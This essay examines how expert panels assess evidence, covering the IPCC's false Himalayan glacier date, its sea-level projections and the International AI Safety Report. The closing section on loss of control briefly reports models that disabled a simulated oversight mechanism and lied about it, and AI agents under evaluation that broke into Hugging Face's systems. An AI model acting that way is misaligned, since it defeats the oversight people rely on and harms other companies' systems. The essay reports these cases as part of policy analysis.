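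The authors handled the other ten comments, preserved in the IPCC's *Government and Expert Review of Second Order Draft* (2006), in much the same way. Poh Poh Wong, of the National University of Singapore, asked for retreat rates from outside Asia, since a table of Himalayan glaciers can't show that they are retreating faster than others. The authors replied "Revised the section" but added no such rates. Saltz asked what the word "its" referred to in the sentence about total area. The authors answered "Glaciers" and didn't change the word. Banerjee and Collins checked the eight replies in which the authors reported a revision and found the final text unchanged in five cases.

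One edit may even have made the paragraph harder to follow. Saltz asked the authors to delete a sentence that began with "the" and ended with "rate", and they did. The sentence was probably Chettri's line about "the glacier" decaying at catastrophic rates, which comes just before "Its total area will shrink" in her article. Without that line, "its" had no singular noun to refer to.

The twelve comments came from only five people, none of whom wrote that 2035 was wrong. Saltz objected to the inconsistency, and Fowler's comment was about a line slightly further down the page. The government of Japan came closer to doing so, questioning in two comments how probable the melting was. The authors responded by adding "likely" before "shrink" but did not change the stronger sentence about disappearance.

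In the same file, the heads of Working Group II complained about the chapter as a whole, saying its authors "haven't properly paid attention to the review comments". The authors replied, "Hopefully addressed this time".

### India's objection to the summary

The draft Summary for Policymakers contained a similar line, saying that the Himalayan glaciers could shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometers by the 2030s. The Indian government called this "a very drastic conclusion" and asked for it to be either referenced or deleted. The Hindu reported that the authors removed the line in response, but that India's own reviewers had missed the more drastic claim in the chapter, apparently because they had read only the summary.

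India may deserve less credit for the removal of the glacier claim from the summary. The authors replied to its comment that they had removed the boxes in that part of the summary and cut each region to eight or ten lines. In the IPCC's file of government comments, about 25 consecutive comments on the same part got exactly the same reply, including one from Finland about a stray space in "CO2". The authors were restructuring the whole passage and may have cut the glacier claim along with the rest. The claim remained in the longer Technical Summary, which governments do not approve line by line.

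Even so, India asked a better question than the chapter's reviewers did. Clair Hanson, of Working Group II's support staff, had pointed out that the glacier section had only one reference. Adding references would answer her comment, and the WWF report was one of those added. Answering India meant either finding support for the claim or dropping it from the summary.

### Did the authors trespass?

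The glaciologist Georg Kaser complained of "a kind of amateurism" among the regional experts in charge of the chapter (Hood, 2010, *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*). He said they might have been good hydrologists or botanists, but they had no knowledge of glaciology. If he is right, they fit Ballantyne's definition of trespassers well, because they were experts who made a confident claim in a field whose evidence they could not assess.

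The IPCC already had the knowledge that its Asia chapter lacked. Working Group I had a 45-page chapter on snow and ice, *Observations* (Lemke, Ren and colleagues). Its author list includes Kaser as a lead author and Graham Cogley, who later exposed the error in *Science*, as a contributor. A second post on RealClimate (2010) faults the Asia authors for citing an unreliable outside source instead of their colleagues' projections.

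Kaser says he gave a warning in late 2006, some months before publication. Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), on a blog critical of the IPCC, quotes a newspaper report saying that he wrote to Murari Lal, a lead author of the Asia chapter. Lal denied receiving any letter and said Kaser had not contacted the other authors either. Without the letter, outsiders can't tell who is right. The warning would have come too late for the formal review anyway, because the deadline printed on the second draft, the IPCC's *Asia* (2006), was July 21. The authors had to record an answer to every reviewer comment sent by that date, even one about a missing comma, but a letter from one of the best-qualified people in the organization would not have entered the record if it came a few months later.

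The glaciologists were partly responsible for missing the mistake. Kaser told Hood that "everyone was focussed" on Working Group I's volume, which his colleagues found much more attractive to work on. He thought a single glaciologist could have caught the mistake by reading the Asia chapter carefully, according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010). The IPCC had divided the work between ice experts and regional writers without making sure that the ice experts read what the Asia chapter said about glaciers.

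The way the IPCC picked authors made the error more likely. The InterAcademy Council found that the regional chapters had few lead authors from outside their regions, and that five of the seven chapters had at most one outside contributing author. Some of the best experts on a region live elsewhere. The heads of Working Group II counted six authors from China, five from Japan and one from India on the Asia team, and asked for more from India, Malaysia and Indonesia. That was a reasonable request for a chapter about Asia, but it would not by itself have brought in anyone who studied glaciers.

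Still, the preference for local authors can't be the whole explanation, because India has glaciologists. Hasnain was one, and he might have been an obvious choice. But two magazines attributed the date to him, rightly or not, so he might not have struck it out. Ballantyne's advice to bring a colleague from the other field works only if the colleague represents that field fairly, and the Asia authors would have had trouble judging that.

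### Carelessness, weak editors and unreviewed sources

Carelessness, rather than trespassing, is the simplest explanation for the state of the paragraph. An author with no training in glaciology could have noticed that the ice was supposed to vanish and also to cover 100,000 square kilometers, and Saltz's comment pointed this out. Carelessness does less to explain the false date. If a careful botanist had accepted Saltz's point and deleted the sentence about total area, the paragraph would have been consistent but still false, and probably more convincing.

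The InterAcademy Council put much of the blame on the review editors, who let the authors ignore comments or answer them without changing anything. Nearly everyone the Council consulted wanted these editors to have more authority. The editors also weren't independent, because they were chosen by the leaders of each working group, who are responsible for its report. The Asia chapter's authors did have a lot to handle, with 882 comments on the first draft, 671 on the second and instructions to cut nine pages. Stricter editors would have improved the paragraph by insisting on a clear noun in place of "its", on figures for other regions and on a look at Fowler's papers, which would have made the authors more cautious, at least about the western Himalayas. But editors can enforce only the comments they receive, and no expert had objected to the date.

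Cogley and colleagues argue that peer review and reliance on peer-reviewed work would have prevented the errors. Working Group II does rely more than Working Group I on unreviewed sources. The Council cites an analysis of 14,000 references in the IPCC's previous assessment, in which peer-reviewed articles made up 84% of the references in Working Group I's volume, 59% in Working Group II's and 36% in Working Group III's. Much of what is known about adapting to climate change comes from governments, aid agencies and farmers' cooperatives, so excluding unreviewed sources would lose useful information. The IPCC's rules already required authors to assess these sources critically and flag them in the reference list. The Council considered the rules adequate but found that authors often didn't follow them.

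The IPCC's failure to read its source closely did at least as much harm as the source's lack of peer review. WWF's *Overview of Glaciers* repeated the false date, so nobody should have relied on it for that. But it also gave the correct area of the Himalayan glaciers, 33,000 square kilometers, and the correct rate of retreat for the Pindari. Anyone who had compared it with the IPCC paragraph that cites it would have found both figures.

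All three rival explanations are partly right, but they mostly explain why nobody corrected the paragraph. Lack of competence better explains how its authors could find the date plausible when glaciologists found it absurd. Their trespassing was unusually passive, because they repeated an answer instead of working one out. Levy and Varley's point that trespassers lack a sense of whom to defer to fits them better than a charge of overconfidence, since they deferred to a magazine when they could have asked Kaser.

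A sentence from a magazine gained the authority of an IPCC finding, though there is no sign that anyone intended to disguise its source. People repeated it in good faith, and Cogley and colleagues report that the IPCC's chairman was among them.

### The correction

The false date stood for almost three years. Cogley began looking up the sources only in late 2009, after a new study of the Himalayan glaciers started a discussion among glaciologists. On January 20, 2010, the IPCC (2010) admitted that the paragraph contained "poorly substantiated estimates" and had been written without applying the required standards of evidence. The chair, the vice-chairs and the heads of the working groups jointly expressed regret, answering for an error that others had made. Their statement did not mention the year 2035 or give a better estimate. They stood by the broader conclusion, which did not depend on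 the faulty paragraph, that glaciers would lose mass faster during this century and that water supplies would suffer.

In its list of corrections, the IPCC (2013) replaced both sentences with the statement that many Himalayan glaciers are retreating. It changed 135.2 to 23.5 and removed the line that had reached the Technical Summary. It also corrected an estimate of the water the glaciers hold from about 12,000 cubic kilometers to "several thousand".

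The IPCC agreed to improve its reviewing before the next assessment. The InterAcademy Council had recommended formal criteria for choosing authors, outside experts for regional chapters where their contribution was essential, stricter handling of unreviewed sources, and review editors who used their authority. It also proposed that these editors summarize the most important criticisms of each chapter so that authors could concentrate on them. That would save time, but it might not have helped here, because an editor looking for the main problems in 526 expert comments on the Asia chapter could easily have passed over a short question about 100,000 square kilometers. The Council's less prominent suggestion that the IPCC seek out reviewers for topics that attract little criticism would have done more. The Council noted that a chapter's best reviewers may be another working group's authors.

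A glaciologist brought in that way could have struck out the date but not replaced it with a firm one. In Science News' *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*, Lonnie Thompson of Ohio State University estimated that scientists were monitoring about 600 of the region's 46,000 or so glaciers. Of those, 95% were retreating, though not demonstrably faster than glaciers in many other parts of the world. Hardly anyone had measured the glaciers' thickness, which is needed to work out how long they will last. The scandal prompted much new research. By 2020 a glacier scientist could report in The Conversation that the Himalayas would lose two thirds of their ice by 2100 if the world missed its climate targets.

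## How the IPCC's division into chapters shaped its sea-level projections

The IPCC's 2007 assessment, which contained the false glacier date, also projected how far the sea would rise by the 2090s. Its main figures left out the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would start to flow into the sea much faster. This time the IPCC had competent authors working within their own fields on the oceans, the ice and the future climate, but it spread their findings over four chapters, and combining them was difficult.

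### The fields behind one number

Slides from the University of Reading list the causes of sea-level rise: the ocean expands as it warms, glaciers and ice sheets lose ice, and less water stays on land. Oceanographers study the expansion and glaciologists measure the ice. Ice-sheet modelers calculate how Greenland and Antarctica will respond to warming. None of them can say how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which is partly a question for economists because it depends on population, economic growth and energy use.

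The IPCC connects these fields with scenarios, which are consistent descriptions of possible futures and their emissions. The 2007 assessment used six scenarios from a 2000 special report. In A1FI, the world economy grows very fast on fossil fuels, while in B1 it shifts toward services and clean technology. A modeler can then estimate how far the sea will rise if emissions follow A1FI. This is Ballantyne's conditional claim, except that every field assumes the same scenario.

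A shared scenario lets people work together without judging one another's subjects, but someone still has to judge the scenario. The IPCC told readers to consider all six scenarios equally sound, and Working Group I noted that it had not assessed them. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprints much of a 2007 article in *Science* by the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, who objected that the scenarios' creators had not set out to cover the full range of possible emissions. The range of sea-level projections therefore doesn't show how likely the sea is to end up within it.

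### What the 2007 table left out

The IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 38 centimeters under scenario B1 and 26 to 59 centimeters under scenario A1FI between the last two decades of the 20th century and the 2090s. These figures appeared under the heading "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

That exclusion mattered because an ice sheet loses ice by flowing into the sea as well as by melting, and the flow can speed up suddenly. In early 2002, a large section of Larsen B, a floating ice shelf beside the Antarctic Peninsula, disintegrated within about five weeks. The glaciers it had been holding back then accelerated. *Antarctica and the IPCC*, an article in the journal *Antarctic Science*, states that no existing model could simulate these events. The West Antarctic ice sheet, farther south, holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five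 meters.

The IPCC assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003. In the text below the table, it added that if the flow increased in proportion to warming, the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 centimeters, taking the highest from 59 to as much as 79. It could not rule out even larger values, and said it understood the process too poorly to give an upper bound.

### One ice sheet in four chapters

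For the 2007 report, the leaders of Working Group I decided not to give sea level its own chapter. They divided it among the chapters on snow and ice, the oceans, ancient climates and projections (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, *Discerning Experts*, 2019). As a result, different chapters covered the past, present and future of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

The snow and ice chapter reported that Antarctica had been losing ice since at least 1993. The projections chapter reported that Antarctica would gain ice in model projections, because a warmer atmosphere would bring more snow. If the climate stabilized in 2100, the extra snow would lower sea level by 0.4 to 2 millimeters a year. The same chapter warned that the loss of ice shelves could reverse this, and referred readers to the snow and ice chapter for details. The two findings are compatible, since one is about the present and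 the other about the future. But neither team could say whether the present loss was a temporary fluctuation or the start of a much larger loss.

For *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed participants and studied IPCC documents to find out why the 2007 report gave no projection for West Antarctica. The report's authors agreed that new data were the main reason. The researchers argue that new writing teams and the new chapter structure made the uncertainty harder to handle. They also point out that other IPCC authors published numbers without agreeing on a single figure. Those assessing how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide printed the full spread of estimates, with probabilities. Working Group II gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level and stated its confidence in it.

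The division into chapters is probably a better explanation for the confusing message than for the missing number. In 2001, when no such division existed, the IPCC also left rapid changes in ice flow out of its projections for this century. But it said that a large loss of West Antarctic ice before 2100 was very unlikely, and that the ice sheet could add up to three meters to sea level over the next thousand years. By 2007, new observations had undermined the first claim. A single team might not have found a better number, but it would have had to explain in one place what had changed.

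The sea-level specialist Jonathan Gregory may have tried informally to keep the information consistent across chapters. The climatologist Judith Curry, who quotes the study at length in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), credits him with the attempt. Keeping the chapters consistent is the joining work in Hardwig's chain, and the IPCC would have done better to assign it to a team.

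In *Discerning Experts*, Oppenheimer and colleagues add that scientists on a panel want to give governments a single message. Nearly all the experts agreed that West Antarctica would lose most of its ice over many centuries if the world warmed enough, but they disagreed about whether it could happen sooner, so the view they shared was the less alarming one. This explanation is slightly at odds with the earlier study, whose interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach consensus, though authors can settle for what everyone accepts without being pressed to. Oppenheimer took part in the 2007 assessment, so he knew the process firsthand but was not a neutral observer.

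### How readers took the range

The middle of each of the IPCC's new sea-level ranges was within 10% of the 2001 average. The upper figures had fallen mainly because the IPCC treated some uncertainties differently, as it said in a footnote. Many journalists and bloggers nonetheless took the new figures as good news. *The IPCC sea level numbers* (Stefan, 2007), a post on RealClimate, reported that they were telling readers to expect much less sea-level rise than in the previous report. A climate scientist interviewed for IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* complained that reporters and officials took the range as "the full story".

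Oppenheimer and his colleagues argued in *Science* that the drive for consensus had hidden the more extreme possibilities. Solomon, Alley and three colleagues called the article misleading in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). The signatories, who included Gregory and Peter Lemke, a head of the snow and ice chapter, pointed to the warnings in the summary. Oppenheimer and his colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that people remember numbers and often ignore the qualifications, and that the 59-centimeter figure was frequently cited without any.

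Solomon and colleagues were right that the IPCC had disclosed the omission, and nobody could have given a trustworthy upper limit. But the IPCC had calculated that a proportional increase in ice flow would add 10 to 20 centimeters. If it had put that figure in the table, readers who looked only at the numbers would at least have seen that the ranges were incomplete.

### Three scales for uncertainty

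The IPCC's guidance for the 2007 assessment offered three scales for expressing how sure its authors were, and the InterAcademy Council found that each working group used them differently. This also made it harder for readers to combine sea-level projections with findings about their consequences.

| Scale | What it expresses | Lowest and highest ratings | Main user in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of understanding | Amount of evidence and agreement among experts | "Low agreement, limited evidence" to "high agreement, much evidence" | Working Group III |
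| Confidence | Chance that a finding is correct | "Very low" (under 1 in 10) to "very high" (at least 9 in 10) | Working Group II |
| Likelihood | Probability of a defined outcome | "Exceptionally unlikely" (under 1%) to "virtually certain" (over 99%) | Working Group I |

Some of the differences were justified. Working Group I deals largely with things that can be measured, such as carbon dioxide in the air, whereas Working Group III has to model how people will respond to prices and policies. The Council agreed that probabilities would not have suited most of Working Group III's conclusions. It was more critical of Working Group II, which had expressed high confidence in some claims that had little evidence and in others that were too vague to be proved wrong. One of the vague claims was that harvests in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020", which would be true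 even if they fell by only 1%.

Suppose a minister wanted to know whether cutting emissions would cost more than adapting to a rising sea. In a passage on Africa, Working Group II had high confidence that adapting could cost at least 5 to 10% of GDP toward the end of the century. Working Group III reported, with "high agreement, medium evidence", that the effect of limiting greenhouse gases on global GDP in 2030 would be between a 3% loss and a small gain. These figures don't establish that cutting emissions is cheaper, because the first is for Africa toward the end of the century and the second is for the whole world in 2030.

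But the figures refer to different places and dates. "High confidence" officially meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, although the finding with that label rested on a few unpublished studies. "Medium evidence" does not correspond to any probability. The 3% came from a spread of different models' best estimates, which the Council warned against reading as a prediction interval. The cost of adapting also depends on how far the sea rises, and Working Group I's sea-level figures left out rapid ice flow. Even if each group had been right about its own finding, the minister would have had no way to combine them.

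The Council wanted all three groups to rate evidence and agreement in their summaries, and to reserve probabilities for well-defined outcomes. It also asked authors to record how they reached their ratings, because nobody could tell whose judgments the ratings reflected. The IPCC's new guidance, issued in late 2010, gave all the groups the same two measures. Confidence became a verbal rating based on evidence and agreement, without numerical odds, while likelihood remained a probability. The groups' vocabulary became more consistent, but using the same terms can't reconcile a figure for Africa with one for the world.

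Summaries that span the working groups, such as the Synthesis Report led by the IPCC's chair, can help with this. The 2007 Synthesis Report warned more plainly that the top figures were not upper bounds for sea-level rise. But it scattered the explanation over several bullet points, and it could not add a projection of rapid ice flow because the underlying chapters did not contain one.

### A chapter for sea level

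In 2013, the IPCC's Working Group I gave sea level its own chapter, *Sea Level Change*, and for the first time projected how much Antarctic ice flow would add to this century's rise. According to *Discerning Experts*, this and other changes made the estimated rise by 2100 about 60% larger. Yale Climate Connections' *IPCC's new estimates for increased sea level rise* (2013) also credits better modeling of melting and of the ocean's expansion, and notes that the IPCC had changed its emissions scenarios. These other changes make it hard to say how much the new chapter contributed to the increase.

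Its authors still depended on other chapters. In the IPCC's record of comments on the first draft, the glaciologist Eric Rignot suggested more authors, better cross-references and larger error bars, and asked, "who is afraid of doing that?" On the second draft, a reviewer asked the authors to check that any numbers taken from other chapters were the latest. Because the team knew it was responsible for the whole subject, it could at least act on such comments.

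The new chapter's headline figures were "likely" ranges, which leave up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside them. That chance matters to someone building a sea wall. Willy Aspinall, who studies expert judgment at the University of Bristol, argued that considering only the likely range could lead people to misjudge the risks.

### Asking ice specialists about ice

Aspinall worked on a structured elicitation designed to fill this gap, reported in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019). It brought 22 experts together in two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain. For Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, each expert estimated how much snow would accumulate, how much meltwater would run off and how much ice would flow into the sea. For each quantity they gave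 a middle value, a low value that they thought the truth had only a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they thought it had only a 5% chance of exceeding. The researchers gave more weight to experts who did better on test questions with known answers.

The organizers kept the questions close to what the experts knew by specifying warming of either 2°C or 5°C above preindustrial levels by 2100. An ice specialist therefore did not have to guess how much coal the world would burn or how sensitive the climate was to carbon dioxide.

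The researchers also asked how the parts were connected, for example how likely runoff was to be extremely high if ice flow from Greenland was extremely high. The probability would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but the same warming might drive both. Accounting for such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. People were competent to judge these links because all the parts involved ice.

| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | 5% to 95% range |
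|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 3 to 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 7 to 178 cm |

The researchers then added the ocean's expansion and the melting of smaller glaciers. With 5°C of warming, they found a 5% chance that the sea would rise by more than two meters in total, which is over twice the IPCC's highest figure in 2013. For the ice sheets alone, under comparable warming, the top of their likely range was 94 centimeters, compared with 35 in the IPCC report.

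Higher projections are not necessarily more accurate. The experts had all read much the same literature, some of which described a newly proposed process, the collapse of tall ice cliffs under their own weight. In *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections* (2017), Kopp, DeConto and colleagues had shown that including this process could greatly increase projections for high emissions after 2050. They also found that Antarctica's current retreat is a poor guide to its behavior late in the century, so the experts could not simply extrapolate from satellite observations. A later study, reported in SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”* (2024), found it highly unlikely that the Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica would collapse rapidly this century. If the experts gave too much weight to cliff collapse, averaging their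 answers would not have removed the error.

### A separate line for the worst case

The IPCC's 2021 report dealt with this disagreement by keeping the contested processes out of its main projections and printing a separate, high-end figure. This figure drew on the elicitation by Bamber and colleagues and on a model with collapsing ice cliffs. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the numbers, all for the rise by 2100 compared with the average for 1995 to 2014:

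- With low emissions, counting only processes that scientists can model with medium confidence, the sea rises by 44 centimeters, with a likely range of 32 to 61.
- With high emissions, on the same basis, it rises by 68 centimeters, with a likely range of 55 to 90.
- In a "low-likelihood, high-impact" case, with very high emissions and processes in which scientists have low confidence, the 83rd percentile is 161 centimeters.

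Higher emissions account for part of the gap between 90 and 161 centimeters, so the gap doesn't measure the disagreement about ice. The 17% chance of exceeding 161 centimeters assumes both those higher emissions and that the contested methods are sound. Still, planners now have a number for the danger that the 2007 report described only in words. If the doubts about cliff collapse prove right, the IPCC can lower that number without changing its main projections.

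The 2021 ranges also suggest why two scales are useful. For ice sheets, "likely" describes the spread of results, and "medium confidence" indicates how far to trust the science that produced them. The InterAcademy Council had thought confidence redundant alongside likelihood, since nobody needs to add that they are very confident a double six is unlikely, but that example relies on a model of dice that everyone accepts.

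### Artificial intelligence in the seventh assessment

The IPCC's seventh assessment cycle runs until 2029 or 2030, and its authors have many more studies to read than their predecessors did. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) says the IPCC will have to decide whether to use AI to find studies, assess them and explain the finished reports. Member governments would have to approve a comprehensive policy by consensus.

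An AI system that read every draft chapter in 2007 might well have noticed that one described Antarctica as losing ice and another as gaining it. Somebody would still have had to decide what the present loss implied for the future. Buck and colleagues argue that much of an assessment's value comes from the discussions in which hundreds of scientists reach a shared understanding across disciplines, and they worry that automated synthesis could undermine this process. They also warn that chapters or whole working groups might adopt AI in different ways. Readers would then have to work out whether differences between chapters came from the evidence or the software.

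## The International AI Safety Report

The IPCC inspired the closest thing AI has to a worldwide scientific assessment. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 30 countries, the European Union (EU) and the United Nations (UN) backed a report on the safety of advanced AI. The UK government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. Bengio (2024) acknowledges the IPCC's influence in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. As in the IPCC, governments nominate experts and outsiders review the drafts. But a single chair makes the final decisions on the text, and governments do not approve any of it line by line.

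### Three editions in less than two years

The UK government (2024) launched the project as the State of Science report. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul and credited 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris, and credited 96. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, shortly before a summit in Delhi, and credited more than 100.

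AI has advanced faster than this schedule. Work on the 2025 edition ended on December 5, 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had beaten all earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note under his own name, saying that until recently he had thought one of the results was out of reach. He told readers to assume that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written.

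The team then published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025. It explained the first by saying that the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report" (quoted in Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. As of early December 2026, the February edition appears to be the latest. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so a government that consults it now is reading about the AI systems of a year ago.

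### Who writes and who reviews

Bengio and colleagues list the 2026 contributors by role:

| Role | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | Leads the work and has ultimate responsibility for it |
| Lead writers | 2 | Lead the writing team together with the chair |
| Chapter leads | 3 | Help to lead the writing team |
| Core writers and writing group | 28 | Write the text |
| Senior advisers | 24 | Review the full draft |
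| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | Reviews the full draft and gives technical feedback |
| Civil society groups and companies | About 50 organizations | Review the full draft |
| Informal reviewers | About 70 | Not stated, but they probably review early drafts |

The International AI Safety Report gives two figures for the size of its writing team. In one place, Bengio and colleagues write that the team had "over 30 members". In the introduction, they write that the "writing team included over 100 independent experts", but that number includes the advisory panel, whose members provided "technical feedback only". Someone who reads only the introduction will think the report has about three times as many writers as it does.

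The lists give people's employers but not their fields, so the counts here depend on knowing what each person works on. About 15 of the 24 senior advisers are computer scientists. The others include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political scientist Helen Margetts, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, the safety engineer John McDermid and at least two lawyers, but no biologist. Nicole Wheeler and Richard Moulange, who both work on biosecurity, represent biology in the writing group, which also includes the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Together, the two groups cover at least eight fields, including all five needed to judge the main component claims about AI catastrophe.

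The panel's mix of fields is left to chance, because 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) can each nominate anyone they choose. The 2025 panel included many university researchers, along with someone from Sony and a legal expert who worked for an Italian undersecretary of state.

Bengio and colleagues do not say which of the three leads ran which chapter, who drafted each section, or which reviewers read it. Readers can therefore learn that the team included people who understood pathogens, but not whether those people wrote or checked the pages on pathogens. The IPCC lists each chapter's authors, so readers could notice that its Asia chapter had too few glaciologists. A contribution statement like those in scientific journals would take little effort and solve most of the problem.

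Knowing who wrote a passage would also help readers judge the writers' interests. One possible remedy for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues mention is AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals of their own. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, is trying to build such systems. The passage is short and appears among many other proposals, so there is no sign of favoritism. But readers have to notice the connection to LawZero themselves, and they can't tell whether Bengio drafted the passage.

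### Can reviewers change the text?

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024), a short set of rules, sets out the review procedure. Specialists outside the writing team comment on early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then comment on a combined draft, and the writers use their feedback "where appropriate". A secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The rules don't require anyone to answer each comment or to publish the comments or answers.

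In this respect the AI report is weaker than the IPCC's. IPCC authors could dismiss a comment on the Himalayan glaciers, but they had to record a reply, and outsiders could later see from the record how the error had survived. If the AI report contained a similar mistake, outsiders might trace its source, but they could not find out whether a reviewer had objected.

The choice of reviewers makes it more important to publish their comments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed a text about the dangers of their own products. They know those products best, so leaving them out would be a mistake, as it was to leave radiologists off the Canadian breast-screening panel. Publishing their comments would show what changes they asked for. At least five of the civil society reviewers, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employ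 people who helped write or advise on the report. This makes their reviews less independent, though not worthless.

### The rules for disagreement

The 2024 rules give Bengio the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording, but he and the secretariat first try to get the panel to agree. The panel then sees a nearly final version, and any members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

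This protects dissent better than most research papers do, but it protects the wrong people, or at least too few of them. The rules give the right to a dissenting footnote to members of the panel, whom governments choose, but not to the writers and senior advisers, whom the chair appoints for their expertise. If Wheeler thought a sentence about pathogens was wrong and lost the argument, she would have no right to a footnote, but a legal expert whom a government had put on the panel would.

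It is unclear whether the rules still apply. The UK government wrote the sections on organization and disputes only for the interim report and the first full edition, and promised to review the rules before any further report. The web page that hosts them, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), refers to the upcoming second edition and still includes the statement that the report can note dissenting views. But the only change listed in the page's log, last updated in July 2025, is a new list of panel members. The government seems to have kept using the old rules without publishing a revision.

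The interim report of May 2024 has a page headed "Differing views". The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list nothing similar, although the rules also allowed dissents in footnotes. The panel may have had little to object to, because the writers often report disagreements among experts without taking a side. Alternatively, members may have bargained over the wording until everyone accepted it. The first explanation seems more likely, but only the unpublished comments could settle the question.

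The contributors' account of their disagreements has also become milder. In the first two publications, they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In the 2026 edition, they wrote that they "differ on some points". They may agree more than they used to, but the narrower scope or the editing could also explain the change.

### A chair who need not agree with his own report

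The disclaimer in the first two publications stated that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", nor those of any particular writer, adviser or supporting government. It also gave the chair ultimate responsibility for the report. Taken literally, this meant that Bengio was responsible for a text that did not express his views. In 2026, the wording became "does not necessarily represent", which allows for the possibility that he shares the report's views.

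The two statements are compatible if Bengio's job is like an editor's. He can vouch that the report summarizes the research fairly without accepting every result in it. In Habgood-Coote's terms, he acts as spokesperson but not as guarantor. This is enough for most of the report. Someone can accurately write that "some economists expect modest effects" after reading those economists, even without agreeing with them.

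But the report also makes judgments of its own. In the section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". They cite no source for that sentence, and the disclaimer means that no named person has to believe it. On Gilbert's theory, a group can stand for a claim that its members privately doubt, and this group has said in advance that it may be doing so. Readers know that Bengio must deal with complaints if the judgment is wrong, but they don't know who made it.

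When he speaks in public, Bengio is careful to distinguish his views as a researcher from his statements as chair. According to Transformer, he was speaking as a researcher when he said that it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement on AI. He also spoke as a researcher when he answered "I really don't know" to the question of whether anyone would learn to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions before AI transforms the world.

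### Loss of control in three parts

Bengio and colleagues describe a wide disagreement about loss of control. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Instead of choosing between them or averaging their estimates, Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to three narrower disagreements, and review the evidence on each:

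- **Capability.** They list seven relevant abilities, including deception, long-term planning and copying oneself to new hardware. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. By late 2025, AI agents still lost track of longer tasks, but the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.
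- **Propensity.** A capable system might undermine human control because somebody tells it to, or because training has given it a goal that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.
- **Deployment environment.** The danger depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has fewer opportunities to copy itself than an agent with access to cloud computing.

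The split is useful because it turns a vague argument into questions people can investigate. Machine-learning researchers are competent to judge most of the first two parts. The third also needs people who run power grids and payment systems, and economists who can say whether competition will push firms to grant AI systems too many permissions. Bengio and colleagues assert that firms may face pressure to skimp on costly safeguards. This economic claim appears in a section on machine learning, and it would be good to know whether an economist read it.

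This section connects the three factors with a modest claim, that severe loss of control requires all of them. Almost anyone can check this by thinking about it, since a system that lacks the ability, the tendency or the opportunity to escape control will not escape. If one factor is missing, nobody has to estimate the other two or work out how they interact. The verdict on current systems can therefore rest solely on a claim about capability, which machine-learning researchers are competent to make.

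It is much harder to say how likely the three factors are to occur together, and whether that would be enough for a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues leave this open, and write that researchers have not worked out at what thresholds AI systems would become too dangerous to deploy without safeguards. That seems right, since nobody has a tested method for answering the question, but it is the one governments most want answered.

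An incident in the summer of 2026 tested the verdict on current systems. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio, who also co-chairs that UN body, as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system.

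People stopped the incident, so it was not loss of control in the February edition's sense. The incident suggests that the three factors come in degrees and that having some of each does not determine how bad the outcome will be, which a list of necessary conditions can't show.

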